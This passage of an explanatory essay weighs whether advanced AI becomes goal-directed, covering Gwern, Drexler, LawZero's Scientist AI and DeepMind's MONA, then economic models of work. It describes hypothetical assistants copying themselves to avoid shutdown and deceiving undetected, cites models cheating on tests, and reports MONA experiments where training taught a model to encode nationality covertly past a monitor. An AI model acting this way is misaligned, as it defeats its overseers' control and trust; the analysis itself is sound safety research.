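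Now suppose training has also taught the assistant to count copying itself as a cost, c. If a good purchase is worth V, the assistant copies itself only when

0.9V − c > 0.72V, or c < 0.18V

If an AI's task were to get a television, even a modest dislike of escaping its user's control would be enough to keep it from escaping. If its goal were to end a disease, the value of success, V, might be so large that the same dislike made no difference. This is why safety researchers worry much more about ambitious, open-ended goals than about errands.

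The argument that ordinary aims lead to dangerous ones therefore rests on several assumptions. The system must rank plans by their effects in the world and look far enough ahead for preparation to be worthwhile. Its planning must account for the possibility that someone could switch it off, and it must have some means of preventing this. It must also give too little weight to its user's objections. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, an assistant that has only one minute to search a single shop's catalogue has neither the time nor the means to prevent a shutdown.

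Cold Takes assumes that companies race ahead, use trial and error to make AI more autonomous and ambitious, and take no specific measures against the problems this could cause. It concedes that a company would notice an assistant sending deceptive emails to get a cheap television and train it to stop. It argues that the company can only correct the deception it notices, so the training may also reward an assistant for deceiving people without getting caught. This is a plausible account of how training could go wrong, but tests on trained models are needed to show how often it does.

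### Whether agents are also more intelligent

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents cost less and work faster than tools, and that they also learn and reason better. People might accept slightly slower work from a tool if it is safer than an agent, but Gwern thinks they would have to accept less intelligent work too.

He gives a short proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to answer questions and take no other action. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A is the larger set open to an agent, then for any score S,

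max S over A ≥ max S over T

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it look far enough ahead for its experiments to be worthwhile. He also grants that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent, since the proof's inequality allows the two to be equal.

The proof is correct but settles little, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may find neither. It also compares them only on S, the score the designers chose. If S leaves out harm to other people, the highest-scoring agent could be much worse for the world than the highest-scoring tool. By the same reasoning, an employee who knows the company's bank password can do at least as well as one who doesn't, but most companies still limit who has it.

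Gwern's examples are more persuasive. Many of them show that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to within one milligram, the dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a drug starts to kill cells in a dish. Testing doses at random would take something like a thousand tests, but testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On simple problems like this, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). AlphaGo benefited from choosing too. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

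### Which choices could hurt anyone

These examples all count as agency in Gwern's sense, because the system chooses something. But the choices differ greatly in what they can affect.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Spending more computation on a shadow in a lung scan | None |
| What to study | Training on the hardest scans in a fixed collection | None |
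| How long to think | Working longer on a rare disease | Uses electricity, up to a set limit |
| What to try in a simulation | AlphaGo playing against itself | None |
| What data to ask for | Suggesting a blood test | Only if the doctor agrees |
| What data to collect | Ordering the blood test itself | Direct |

Most of Gwern's examples have little or no direct effect outside the computer. A program that decides which scans to study may have learned to do so from rewards, but it can be an agent in his sense without threatening anyone, because none of its options involves deceiving a person or disabling an off-switch.

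Karnofsky argued that a tool would treat the data it has as fixed and, if more would help, recommend what to collect and why. Developers could let it collect particular kinds of data without human review once that had proved safe. In a hospital, for example, human review takes time and a doctor may refuse a useful test, but the hospital still gets most of the benefit of a well-chosen test.

Tallinn asked him a harder question about what would stop a system from seizing more computers to work on a famous unsolved mathematical problem. An obvious answer is a fixed limit on computing power. When the system reaches the limit, it reports that it has failed. That works as long as the system can't change whatever enforces the limit.

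Many of Gwern's examples also describe how developers build a system, and the finished product need not choose anything. AlphaGo had to play against itself to become superhuman, but afterwards it could have only suggested moves to a human player. A hospital could buy an adviser that had learned from experiments designed by other systems in a laboratory. Such training might still leave the adviser with goals.

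Gwern's argument is stronger for Google Maps itself, because even a tool's answers change the world when enough people follow them. Drivers who take the recommended route create new traffic jams, which people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have complained about. If the developers kept retraining the program and rewarded it for predicting journey times accurately, it could raise its score by sending drivers along routes where traffic is easy to predict, even if those routes are slower. It would then be steering drivers even though it only answered questions. To avoid this, developers would have to prevent the program from learning from the effects of its own advice, which might make its predictions less accurate.

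### Services instead of a single mind

Eric Drexler thinks the whole debate starts from a misleading picture, because researchers usually imagine advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts instead from how people develop AI and what they use it for. Aguirre's proposals resemble Drexler's "AI services".

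Developers build systems to do particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. As they add more, the collection could eventually cover every task that people can do, including developing new services. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Some services would be agents, since a customer might want a driverless car, but progress wouldn't depend on them. Even AI research could advance without any system having to rewrite itself. One service would propose an improvement, another would test it, and developers would decide whether to adopt it.

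A hospital might use one AI service to list diagnoses, another to draft treatments and a third to check the drafts for mistakes, while the doctor makes the choice. The hospital would have very capable help with the whole case, but no single system would pursue the patient's recovery as its own goal.

This is a real alternative to the claim that broad capability needs one goal-directed mind. It partly fits how people use AI in 2026. An OpenAI researcher who runs sixteen agents, for example, gives each a task that ends. But such agents are often copies of the same general model. If the service that drafts treatments and the one that checks them are also copies, they may share blind spots and any goal that training has left in them. And if someone connects the services in a loop with an overall target, as Tallinn suggested, the combination can behave like an agent even if none of its parts does.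 Hospitals would therefore need to control how they connect the services as well as what each one does.

### What the coherence theorems prove

Some writers have used coherence theorems to argue that a highly capable AI must have a goal. According to these theorems, a decision-maker whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not consistent in this way. A trader could keep charging him a small fee to swap what he has for what he prefers, until he had no money left. These writers argue that a very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it must be maximising something.

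Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this does not make it goal-directed in any worrying sense. Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of what happens, and define

U(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every step of h, and 0 otherwise

The robot maximises U perfectly, and anyone can write a similar function for a rock. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't use the theorems to identify which systems would resist being switched off. Karnofsky had made the same point in passing, granting that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps.

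Whether more money or power would be useful to a system depends largely on what its utility function covers. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant describes Google Maps as having a very dull goal. It arranges the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route and is indifferent to everything else. More money or power wouldn't help with that, but they would help a system whose utility depended on profits or on how many patients survive.

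The theorems imply danger only if real systems care about simple facts of that kind. Training might well make them care, since trainers often reward a completed sale or a passed test. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed systems for other reasons, such as their usefulness. His argument shows that the theorems don't prove goals are inevitable, but we still have to study real systems to find out what training produces.

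### Prediction and the source of capability

In 2023 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, compared GPT models to a forklift, which makes its driver much stronger but has no destination of its own. In his view, the models' capability comes mostly from prediction, and the user's prompt supplies the aim.

The way a language model first learns supports him. Its trainers take existing text and adjust the model to increase

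Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the total log-probability it gives to each word, xₜ, after seeing the words before it. Someone has already written the text, so the model can't raise its score by changing what comes next. It gains nothing by misleading a reader or preparing for the future. If most of a model's knowledge and skill comes from this stage, then most of it comes from training that does not reward influence over the world. Bengio and colleagues have tried to develop this idea into a formal design for a predictor without goals.

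Gwern points out, however, that GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, could convincingly play the part of an agent. People often write about people who want things, and a model that predicts such writing well can also continue it in character. A predictor might therefore act out a dangerous goal if a prompt called for one. But that goal would depend on the prompt, which makes it very different from a goal the model kept across all its conversations.

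Barak's account also fits the models of 2023 better than today's agents. Companies now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the score depends on the model's actions. A coding agent may still get most of its knowledge from prediction, while reinforcement learning trains it to keep working until the program runs.

### Whether training for hard tasks produces drive

Yudkowsky now rests most of his case on that last stage of training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot get a docile tool simply by wanting one. In this account, training reinforces whatever succeeds, including undetected cheating. As developers train AI to be more effective, it tends to become "more driven", and longer tasks require it to take more initiative. The page cites models that cheated on programming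 tests or escaped a test environment to fix it.

The best reply is that persisting at a task differs from having a goal that outlasts it. A coding agent that tries six ways to fix a bug is driven in the ordinary sense. But if its trainers end each attempt once they have scored it, they give the agent no direct reward for protecting itself afterwards or gaining power to use later. The examples of cheating fit this reading. A model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem has served its user badly, but it need only be aiming for a high score on that test. Trainers can also reward an agent for asking permission or stopping when it reaches a limit.

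Soares doubts that such training would go deep enough, and Karnofsky considers the case for this view in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. On this view, rewarding AI for results on ever more ambitious and creative work pushes it towards instrumental goals. If people also train it to avoid obviously dangerous actions, it may learn to avoid only what looks dangerous to its overseers. Karnofsky admits that he can't state a simple rule for what it should avoid. Developing a poisonous chemical, for example, could be an attack or useful research, depending on the situation.

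Neither side can settle this by argument, because the answer depends on how training generalises to situations the trainers never checked. The reply is stronger for short tasks. A model that answers a question in ten seconds has nothing to gain from more computing power or a backup copy. An agent that works on a research project for several days might gain from both before the project ends, so it could learn to seek them even if it kept no goal afterwards. Developers could reduce the danger by breaking the project into short pieces, or by rewarding steps that a person has approved instead of the final result. Either method would remove some of the independence that makes the agent worth buying.

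## Designs for AI with no goals of its own

A model's goals depend partly on what its training rewards, and two research groups have designed training methods around that fact. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a group that wants to build a highly intelligent predictor with no goals. A group at Google DeepMind still trains an agent, but its method removes the incentive to learn plans that people can't follow.

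Bengio's group works at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero calls its predictor Scientist AI, after an ideal scientist who explains the world without trying to change it.

### Intelligence without the rest of agency

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, which are the actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but cannot move, may be brilliant but has no affordances.

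*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that taking away an AI's intelligence, means of acting or goals greatly reduces the danger. A clever system can't affect anything without means of acting, however strong its goals, and it has no reason to use those means in any particular direction if it has no goals. LawZero therefore wants to raise intelligence as far as it can while limiting the means of acting and removing goals. Such a system could be both very general and very intelligent, which are two of the properties on Aguirre's test. Its safety would rest mostly on its lack of goals, which his test doesn't measure.

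Under LawZero's strict definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort scans into "healthy" and "diseased" only by fitting the data has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers count every diseased scan twice. Hospitals often want that preference because missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. In LawZero's design, the predictor would report the plain probability, and designers would put any caution in the surrounding software, where people can see it.

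Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the predictor: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely. Only the first fits a world in which AI remains a tool. In the second, for example, companies would still be using agents.

### From raw text to a probability

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how the system would turn raw text into an answer.

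Scientist AI starts by rewriting its training text so that most sentences are recorded as something somebody said. "This drug halves heart attacks" becomes "the manufacturer claimed in 2024 that this drug halves heart attacks", which is true even if the drug is useless. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as plain facts. The text is rewritten because people write to persuade, sell and entertain, and according to LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, a model that learns to imitate their writing can pick up their goals too. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if someone flooded the internet with pages saying the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people making it.

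The predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given all these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability left after starting from an initial estimate (the prior) and updating it on the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the fixed collection of records. The prior favours simple explanations.

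Suppose the prior gives the drug a 10% chance of working. The manufacturer would claim success 95% of the time if the drug worked, and 60% of the time if it didn't. After the predictor sees the claim, the probability should be

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15

A hundred more copies of the same leaflet should hardly change the probability that the drug works, since the manufacturer would print them either way. But a trial result that is ten times more likely if the drug works than if it doesn't should raise that probability to about 64%.

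No computer can do this calculation exactly for every statement, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Its training score is perfect only if all its answers match the posterior.

Another network, the explainer, suggests statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the drug works" or "the manufacturer hid a bad trial". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system can average over several sets of explanations to improve its answer. Whenever someone has made a claim, the explainer must include "the claim is true" among its suggestions, so that the predictor estimates whether the claim is true as well as what people say about it. LawZero believes the explainer can be biased or misleading without much harm, because a neutral predictor judges its suggestions. The explainer also gives a doctor some reasons to read alongside the probability.

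Finally, a scaffold of ordinary code passes questions to the predictor, calls other tools if necessary and decides whether to release the answer. Any agency the system needs belongs in this scaffold, which people can audit.

### Training that ignores consequences

Most chat assistants learn partly by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Those ratings depend on how an answer affects the reader, so flattery can raise them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes flattery as a mild effect of a pressure that could also produce deception or resistance to shutdown.

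LawZero's alternative is **consequence-invariant** training, which never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its score depends on whether a forecast fits the evidence, not on whether the outcome is good.

Scoring the hospital's adviser against a fixed set of past records would remove the reward that could teach it to skew its ranking to lower readmissions. How the doctor uses an answer never affects that round of training, although the hospital may add the patient's record to the data for a later predictor.

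This rule is demanding because it also covers the choice between finished versions. A company couldn't choose a version because it brought more customers back, or even because patients recovered more often with it. It would have to choose by tests on fixed data. Normal product testing would break the rule, and a hospital has good medical reasons to want tests based on how patients fare.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues give a toy example in which a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The forecast affects the odds, so any stated chance of "up" between 25% and 75% turns out to be right. The predictor could therefore steer the counter by choosing which of these accurate forecasts to give.

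The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry to deal with this. If two futures are equally likely on the evidence, training must treat a predictor as it would treat the same predictor with those futures swapped. A predictor that fully respected this symmetry would have to treat +3 as the mirror image of −3. It could not push the counter towards +5 from both sides, but it could push it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they have not worked out for the real world. For self-fulfilling forecasts, they propose that the scaffold choose among the accurate answers by a published rule, such as lowest risk of harm.

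### The guardrail in numbers

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a particular harm is if the answer goes out, p₁, and how likely it is if the system says nothing, p₀. It then compares the log-odds:

excess = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the system says nothing and 1% if it answers. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, so the excess is about 2.3. If the designers set the threshold at 1, the system withholds the answer. A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7.

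Because the rule compares odds, it can allow a large increase in risk and block a tiny one. The system would release an answer that raised a risk from 10% to 20%, an excess of 0.8, but withhold one that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, an excess of 1.1. A hospital would probably want a separate limit on the total risk.

Small increases can also add up. Ten answers in a row could each add 0.9 and pass, but if their effects simply accumulated, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 89%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole series of answers. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers but leave the details to later work.

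The rule also assumes that not answering is safe. That is often reasonable for a question about dangerous chemicals, but much less so for a question from a man with chest pain. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Someone must also define the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. The design's proponents concede that a definition that could withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI safe. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for this design because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. The predictor has no training signal that would lead it to look for loopholes.

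### What the safety bound proves

Real training does not make the predictor match the posterior perfectly. If it did, and the posterior's own warnings were good enough to keep the guarded system safe, there would be little left to prove. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to stop at a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the probability of the chosen harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place.

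They sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. They prove that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the upper bound would be 100%, which is no limit at all.

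The proof is short because the difficult claims are in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous predictors are rare, since serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. To allow this, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

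They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not require independence. But the number may greatly understate the danger, because the errors of neural networks often have a common cause. A single blind spot for harm that builds up slowly could produce all 10,000 mistakes.

The other assumption is that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance supports this, because the training score doesn't reward causing harm. Dangerous predictors could become much more common only if they happened to share some feature that training does favour. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether they do.

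Neither R nor C can be calculated directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The bands that matter most are especially hard to check, because a network with random settings almost never predicts well. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows what researchers would have to establish, and it is not yet evidence that a real system would be safe.

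It also covers only the danger that the predictor itself acts as if it had a hidden goal. It leaves out people who misuse an honest predictor, and errors caused by too little data or computing power. It doesn't cover trick questions, biased data, several predictors interacting, or an agent built around the predictor. The omission of agents matters most for the middle path, because so many companies want them.

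### How well the replies hold up

One objection that Bengio and colleagues answer is that a capable predictor might try to make the world easier to predict, as a navigation program might send drivers along slow but predictable roads. They reply that the training data are fixed, so influencing the world cannot improve the predictor's score. That works for a single round of training, but over many rounds the predictor's answers affect the world, which then supplies the next set of data. Staff would also be rewarding influence if they kept whichever version made the best forecasts once deployed. The rules forbid this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was following them.

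Another objection is that the predictor may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the explainer must give reasons in plain language that help the system predict. A false reason will tend to conflict with other probabilities and lower the training score. They admit this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. The method is therefore better at exposing a bad argument than at proving that a good one is complete.

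It is also unclear whether a system can learn facts from data that consists mostly of claims. The reply is that one fact often explains many records. If a drug causes nausea, that fact explains trial results, doctors' letters and patients' complaints. This is a good answer when each source has observed the same thing independently. It is weaker when people copy one another or share a prejudice, because the shared belief would explain the records just as well. Bengio and colleagues treat the reply as an assumption to test. For moral questions, they promise that the system will record who holds which view, but not that it will find the right one.

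Perhaps the hardest objection is that useful AI has to act. Scientists run experiments, and a system that never runs any could fall behind. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, if two theories fit the evidence equally well, Scientist AI will average their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right. The 2025 paper proposes using the predictor's probabilities to design experiments, which people or the scaffold would carry out. This could work well in a laboratory, but it moves the agency into another part of the system, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of that part to future research.

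Users could also turn the predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the 2025 paper and rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should answer only factual questions, and none about how an agent would behave. For example, it would refuse to say what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. But the same restriction could also keep it from telling a doctor how a heart specialist would treat her patient, or whether the patient is likely to take his pills.

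LawZero claims in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's probabilities, but there is clearly a trade-off between safety and usefulness, since the system sometimes withholds answers and leaves the acting to others. LawZero says its current research includes agents built on the predictor, so even the design's supporters don't expect predictions alone to satisfy everyone.

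### No working system so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and no working Scientist AI. It lists what a method for rewriting text as claims must achieve, but does not include a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. None of the papers on LawZero's research page presents a prototype either. The one experimental study there addresses a different question, whether existing language models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity.

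Building the full system could be expensive. Bengio and colleagues plan to start from a network with random settings, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human goals. They argue that their system could, in principle, learn as much as an ordinary language model from the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Even if they are right, a competitive version might need as much computing power as the largest companies use. A cheaper experiment would be to retrain an existing model by LawZero's method and see whether it became more honest or reasoned better. They say this could provide useful evidence, though the retrained model would not have started from random settings, which the safety argument depends on.

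Scientist AI is a detailed argument that an AI can be a capable assistant without goals of its own. Nobody will know how much capability the design gives up until someone builds it and compares it with a leading assistant on difficult questions.

### MONA: an agent with a shorter reach

DeepMind's method gives up less and has had some testing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to take actions but rewards each step without waiting for its results. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had earlier argued that coherence theorems don't prove that capable AI must have dangerous goals.

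Their target is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They are most concerned with hacks that take several steps, since an early step can look harmless while it prepares a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a, in situation s, that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces this with

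r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model trained on people's judgements. The agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only those that make sense to the overseer. Scientist AI's training is stricter, because even predicted consequences can't affect the score.

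The assistant in the earlier example copies itself to another computer so that it will still be running when the television sale starts on Friday. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a good purchase on Friday also reinforces the copying that made it possible. Under MONA, the copying is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it when it happens. She does not need to recognise it as dangerous, because the assistant gains nothing from copying itself if she sees no point in it.

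Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had only two steps. In the third, a program pushed boxes on a simple grid.

| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | High score, poor programs | Lower score, better programs |
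| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the wording | Very high score, by using nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learns to cheat when it plans far enough ahead | Pushes in one box |

The programming experiment shows why the methods differ. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 1 for being correct. The program then passes all the easy tests, adding 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, adding 0.6. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards test writing only by the score for the tests themselves, which is the same for both, so the agent has no reason to make them easy. The agents trained with MONA produced programs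 that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan test, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. After ordinary training, the agent left nationality out but varied its tone according to it. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a worry. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply, while that of the agent trained with MONA hardly changed.

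The loan result is harder to interpret because, in one experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject. So the test shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass on information secretly, but not that the monitor caused it to do so.

The result also depended on how the overseer formed its judgement. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent learned to signal nationality to that copy through its tone, and the cheating came back. Approval therefore has to come from someone's view of whether a step is sensible, not from its outcome. This is difficult for a company because results usually cost much less to collect than expert judgement.

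MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The agent also still has a reason to persuade the overseer that its current action is a good one. It could bring habits from earlier training, since MONA removes only the reward for planning multi-step cheating. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately. An agent that works for eight hours would need many such judgements during training, and a two-step test is little evidence of how well that would go.

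The limit that makes MONA safer also reduces its performance. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer would mark it down. A medical agent might miss a treatment whose early steps look pointless to doctors. An agent trained this way could still become better than people at many tasks, since an overseer can often recognise a good step that she wouldn't have thought of herself. But a strictly one-step agent may fail if the overseer judges steps poorly. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the box test, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, though it could still do well without planning so far ahead that it cheated.

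Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first improve their monitoring, and that MONA would be worthwhile only once systems could learn to evade the monitors. They also note that ordinary training will achieve a higher measured reward almost by definition, because that is what it maximises. In the programming test, ordinary training earned the higher score but produced worse programs. A company under pressure to release the agent with the best score could choose ordinary training even where MONA would give its customers a better product.

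## Economic and bargaining models of human usefulness

An AI without goals of its own could still put people out of work, because its owner might do better without them. Several researchers have modelled when people would stay useful. Their models show which conditions would give a company a reason to keep people and which would remove that reason, but they can't predict what will happen.

### What a human check costs

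Gwern's case against tool AI includes an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up most of a process, the part they leave alone takes up a growing share of the total time.

Suppose a task takes a person five hours, including 30 minutes to check the result. AI then does the other four and a half hours of work k times as fast, while the check still takes 30 minutes. Dropping the check would save this share of the remaining time:

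0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5/k)

If a human check takes 10% of a task's original time and AI does the rest twice as fast, removing the check cuts the new total time by 18%. If the AI is 100 times as fast, removing the check cuts it by 92%. A firm that keeps the check can never finish the task more than ten times faster than before, however good the AI becomes. Gwern concludes that firms may eventually replace the human checker with an AI, even one that is worse in many other ways.

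The arithmetic is right, but dropping the check saves the same 30 minutes in both cases. Those minutes matter a great deal where speed decides who wins, as in share trading. A firm that only wants to finish more tasks can hire more checkers, and each check costs half an hour's pay however fast the AI works. Suppose that pay is $30, and one result in 200 contains an error that would cost $10,000 if missed. The check is then worth $50 per task, so the firm should keep it. Making the AI 100 times faster wouldn't change that value, but making it five times more reliable would cut it to $10, less than the check costs.

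Reliability therefore matters at least as much as speed. Gwern also expects people to lose the skill to check the machine's work as they come to rely on it, until they cause more mistakes than they catch. He accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he thinks the pressure to remove people will never go away.

### New tasks and the Turing Trap

Economists often study automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop and which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks. It also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do, and new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. If a hospital automates ten tasks a year and creates ten that only people can do, its staff have as much to do as before, but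 their share of the work shrinks if it creates only five.

People found new work after earlier waves of automation, but in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that this will continue once machines can do everything the brain does. They break jobs into much smaller "atomistic" tasks, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again. Even a new job like writing prompts for AI combines small tasks that people were doing long before. An AI that could do all the small tasks could therefore do any new job as soon as the job appeared. Until then, people may keep a whole job because AI does one of its small tasks badly.

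The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks developers can influence whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable, depending on whether they build it to imitate people or to do what people can't. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, quotes his argument that people who "remain indispensable for value creation" also keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. Brynjolfsson warns of a "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, in which workers replaced by AI lose the bargaining power they need to demand a different kind of technology.

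This is a good reason to start early, but the choice is harder with general models, which customers can use for either purpose.

### Comparative advantage and its exception

The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni reports, thinks most people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited.

Suppose an AI can make 10 diagnoses or write 20 letters to patients in an hour, while a doctor can make 1 diagnosis or write 10 letters. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to write a letter it could make half a diagnosis, while the doctor could make only a tenth of one. The hospital therefore does best if the AI diagnoses and the doctor writes. An hour she spends on letters frees half an hour of AI time, which is enough for five diagnoses, so she is worth five times as much to the hospital as when she made diagnoses.

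This works only while AI time is scarce. If the hospital can buy another hour for the price of one diagnosis, the doctor's hour of letters saves it only half that price. She still has a comparative advantage in letters, but her hour is worth half what it was before AI.

Smith recognises a worse exception. If companies can turn energy into more computing, they could profit by diverting essential resources from people to AI. The doctor might keep her job, but data centres could outbid her for electricity or raise the price of the land that grows her food.

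### Wages as automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh built a model to study what happens to wages as machines come close to doing every task. Each task has a complexity, i, and machines can do every task below a threshold, I, which rises over time. If k(i) and ℓ(i) are the machinery and labour used on a task, its output is

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) when i < I
y(i) = ℓ(i) when i ≥ I

The economy needs all the tasks, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. People are therefore valuable as long as the tasks left to them hold everything else up. If machines can do a share m of the tasks, and there are K units of machinery and L of labour, labour stays scarce only while

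K/m > L/(1 − m)

Beyond that point there are too many people for the remaining tasks. Some people have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a unit of machinery earns.

This illustration assumes one unit of labour, and that a unit of machinery does as much as a unit of labour on any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is set at 0.5.

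| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of machinery | Wage with 9 units of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. When machines can do 75% of tasks, workers earn four times as much in an economy with more machinery as in one with less, because more machinery depends on the few tasks that still need people. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises wages.

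The long-run result depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there is no maximum and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If there is one, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. In simulations where machines reach it in 20 years or 5, output grows about ten times faster than usual even as wages collapse. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but many hard ones remain. Wages fall, then recover as investment catches up, so low wages would not prove that people had permanently stopped being useful.

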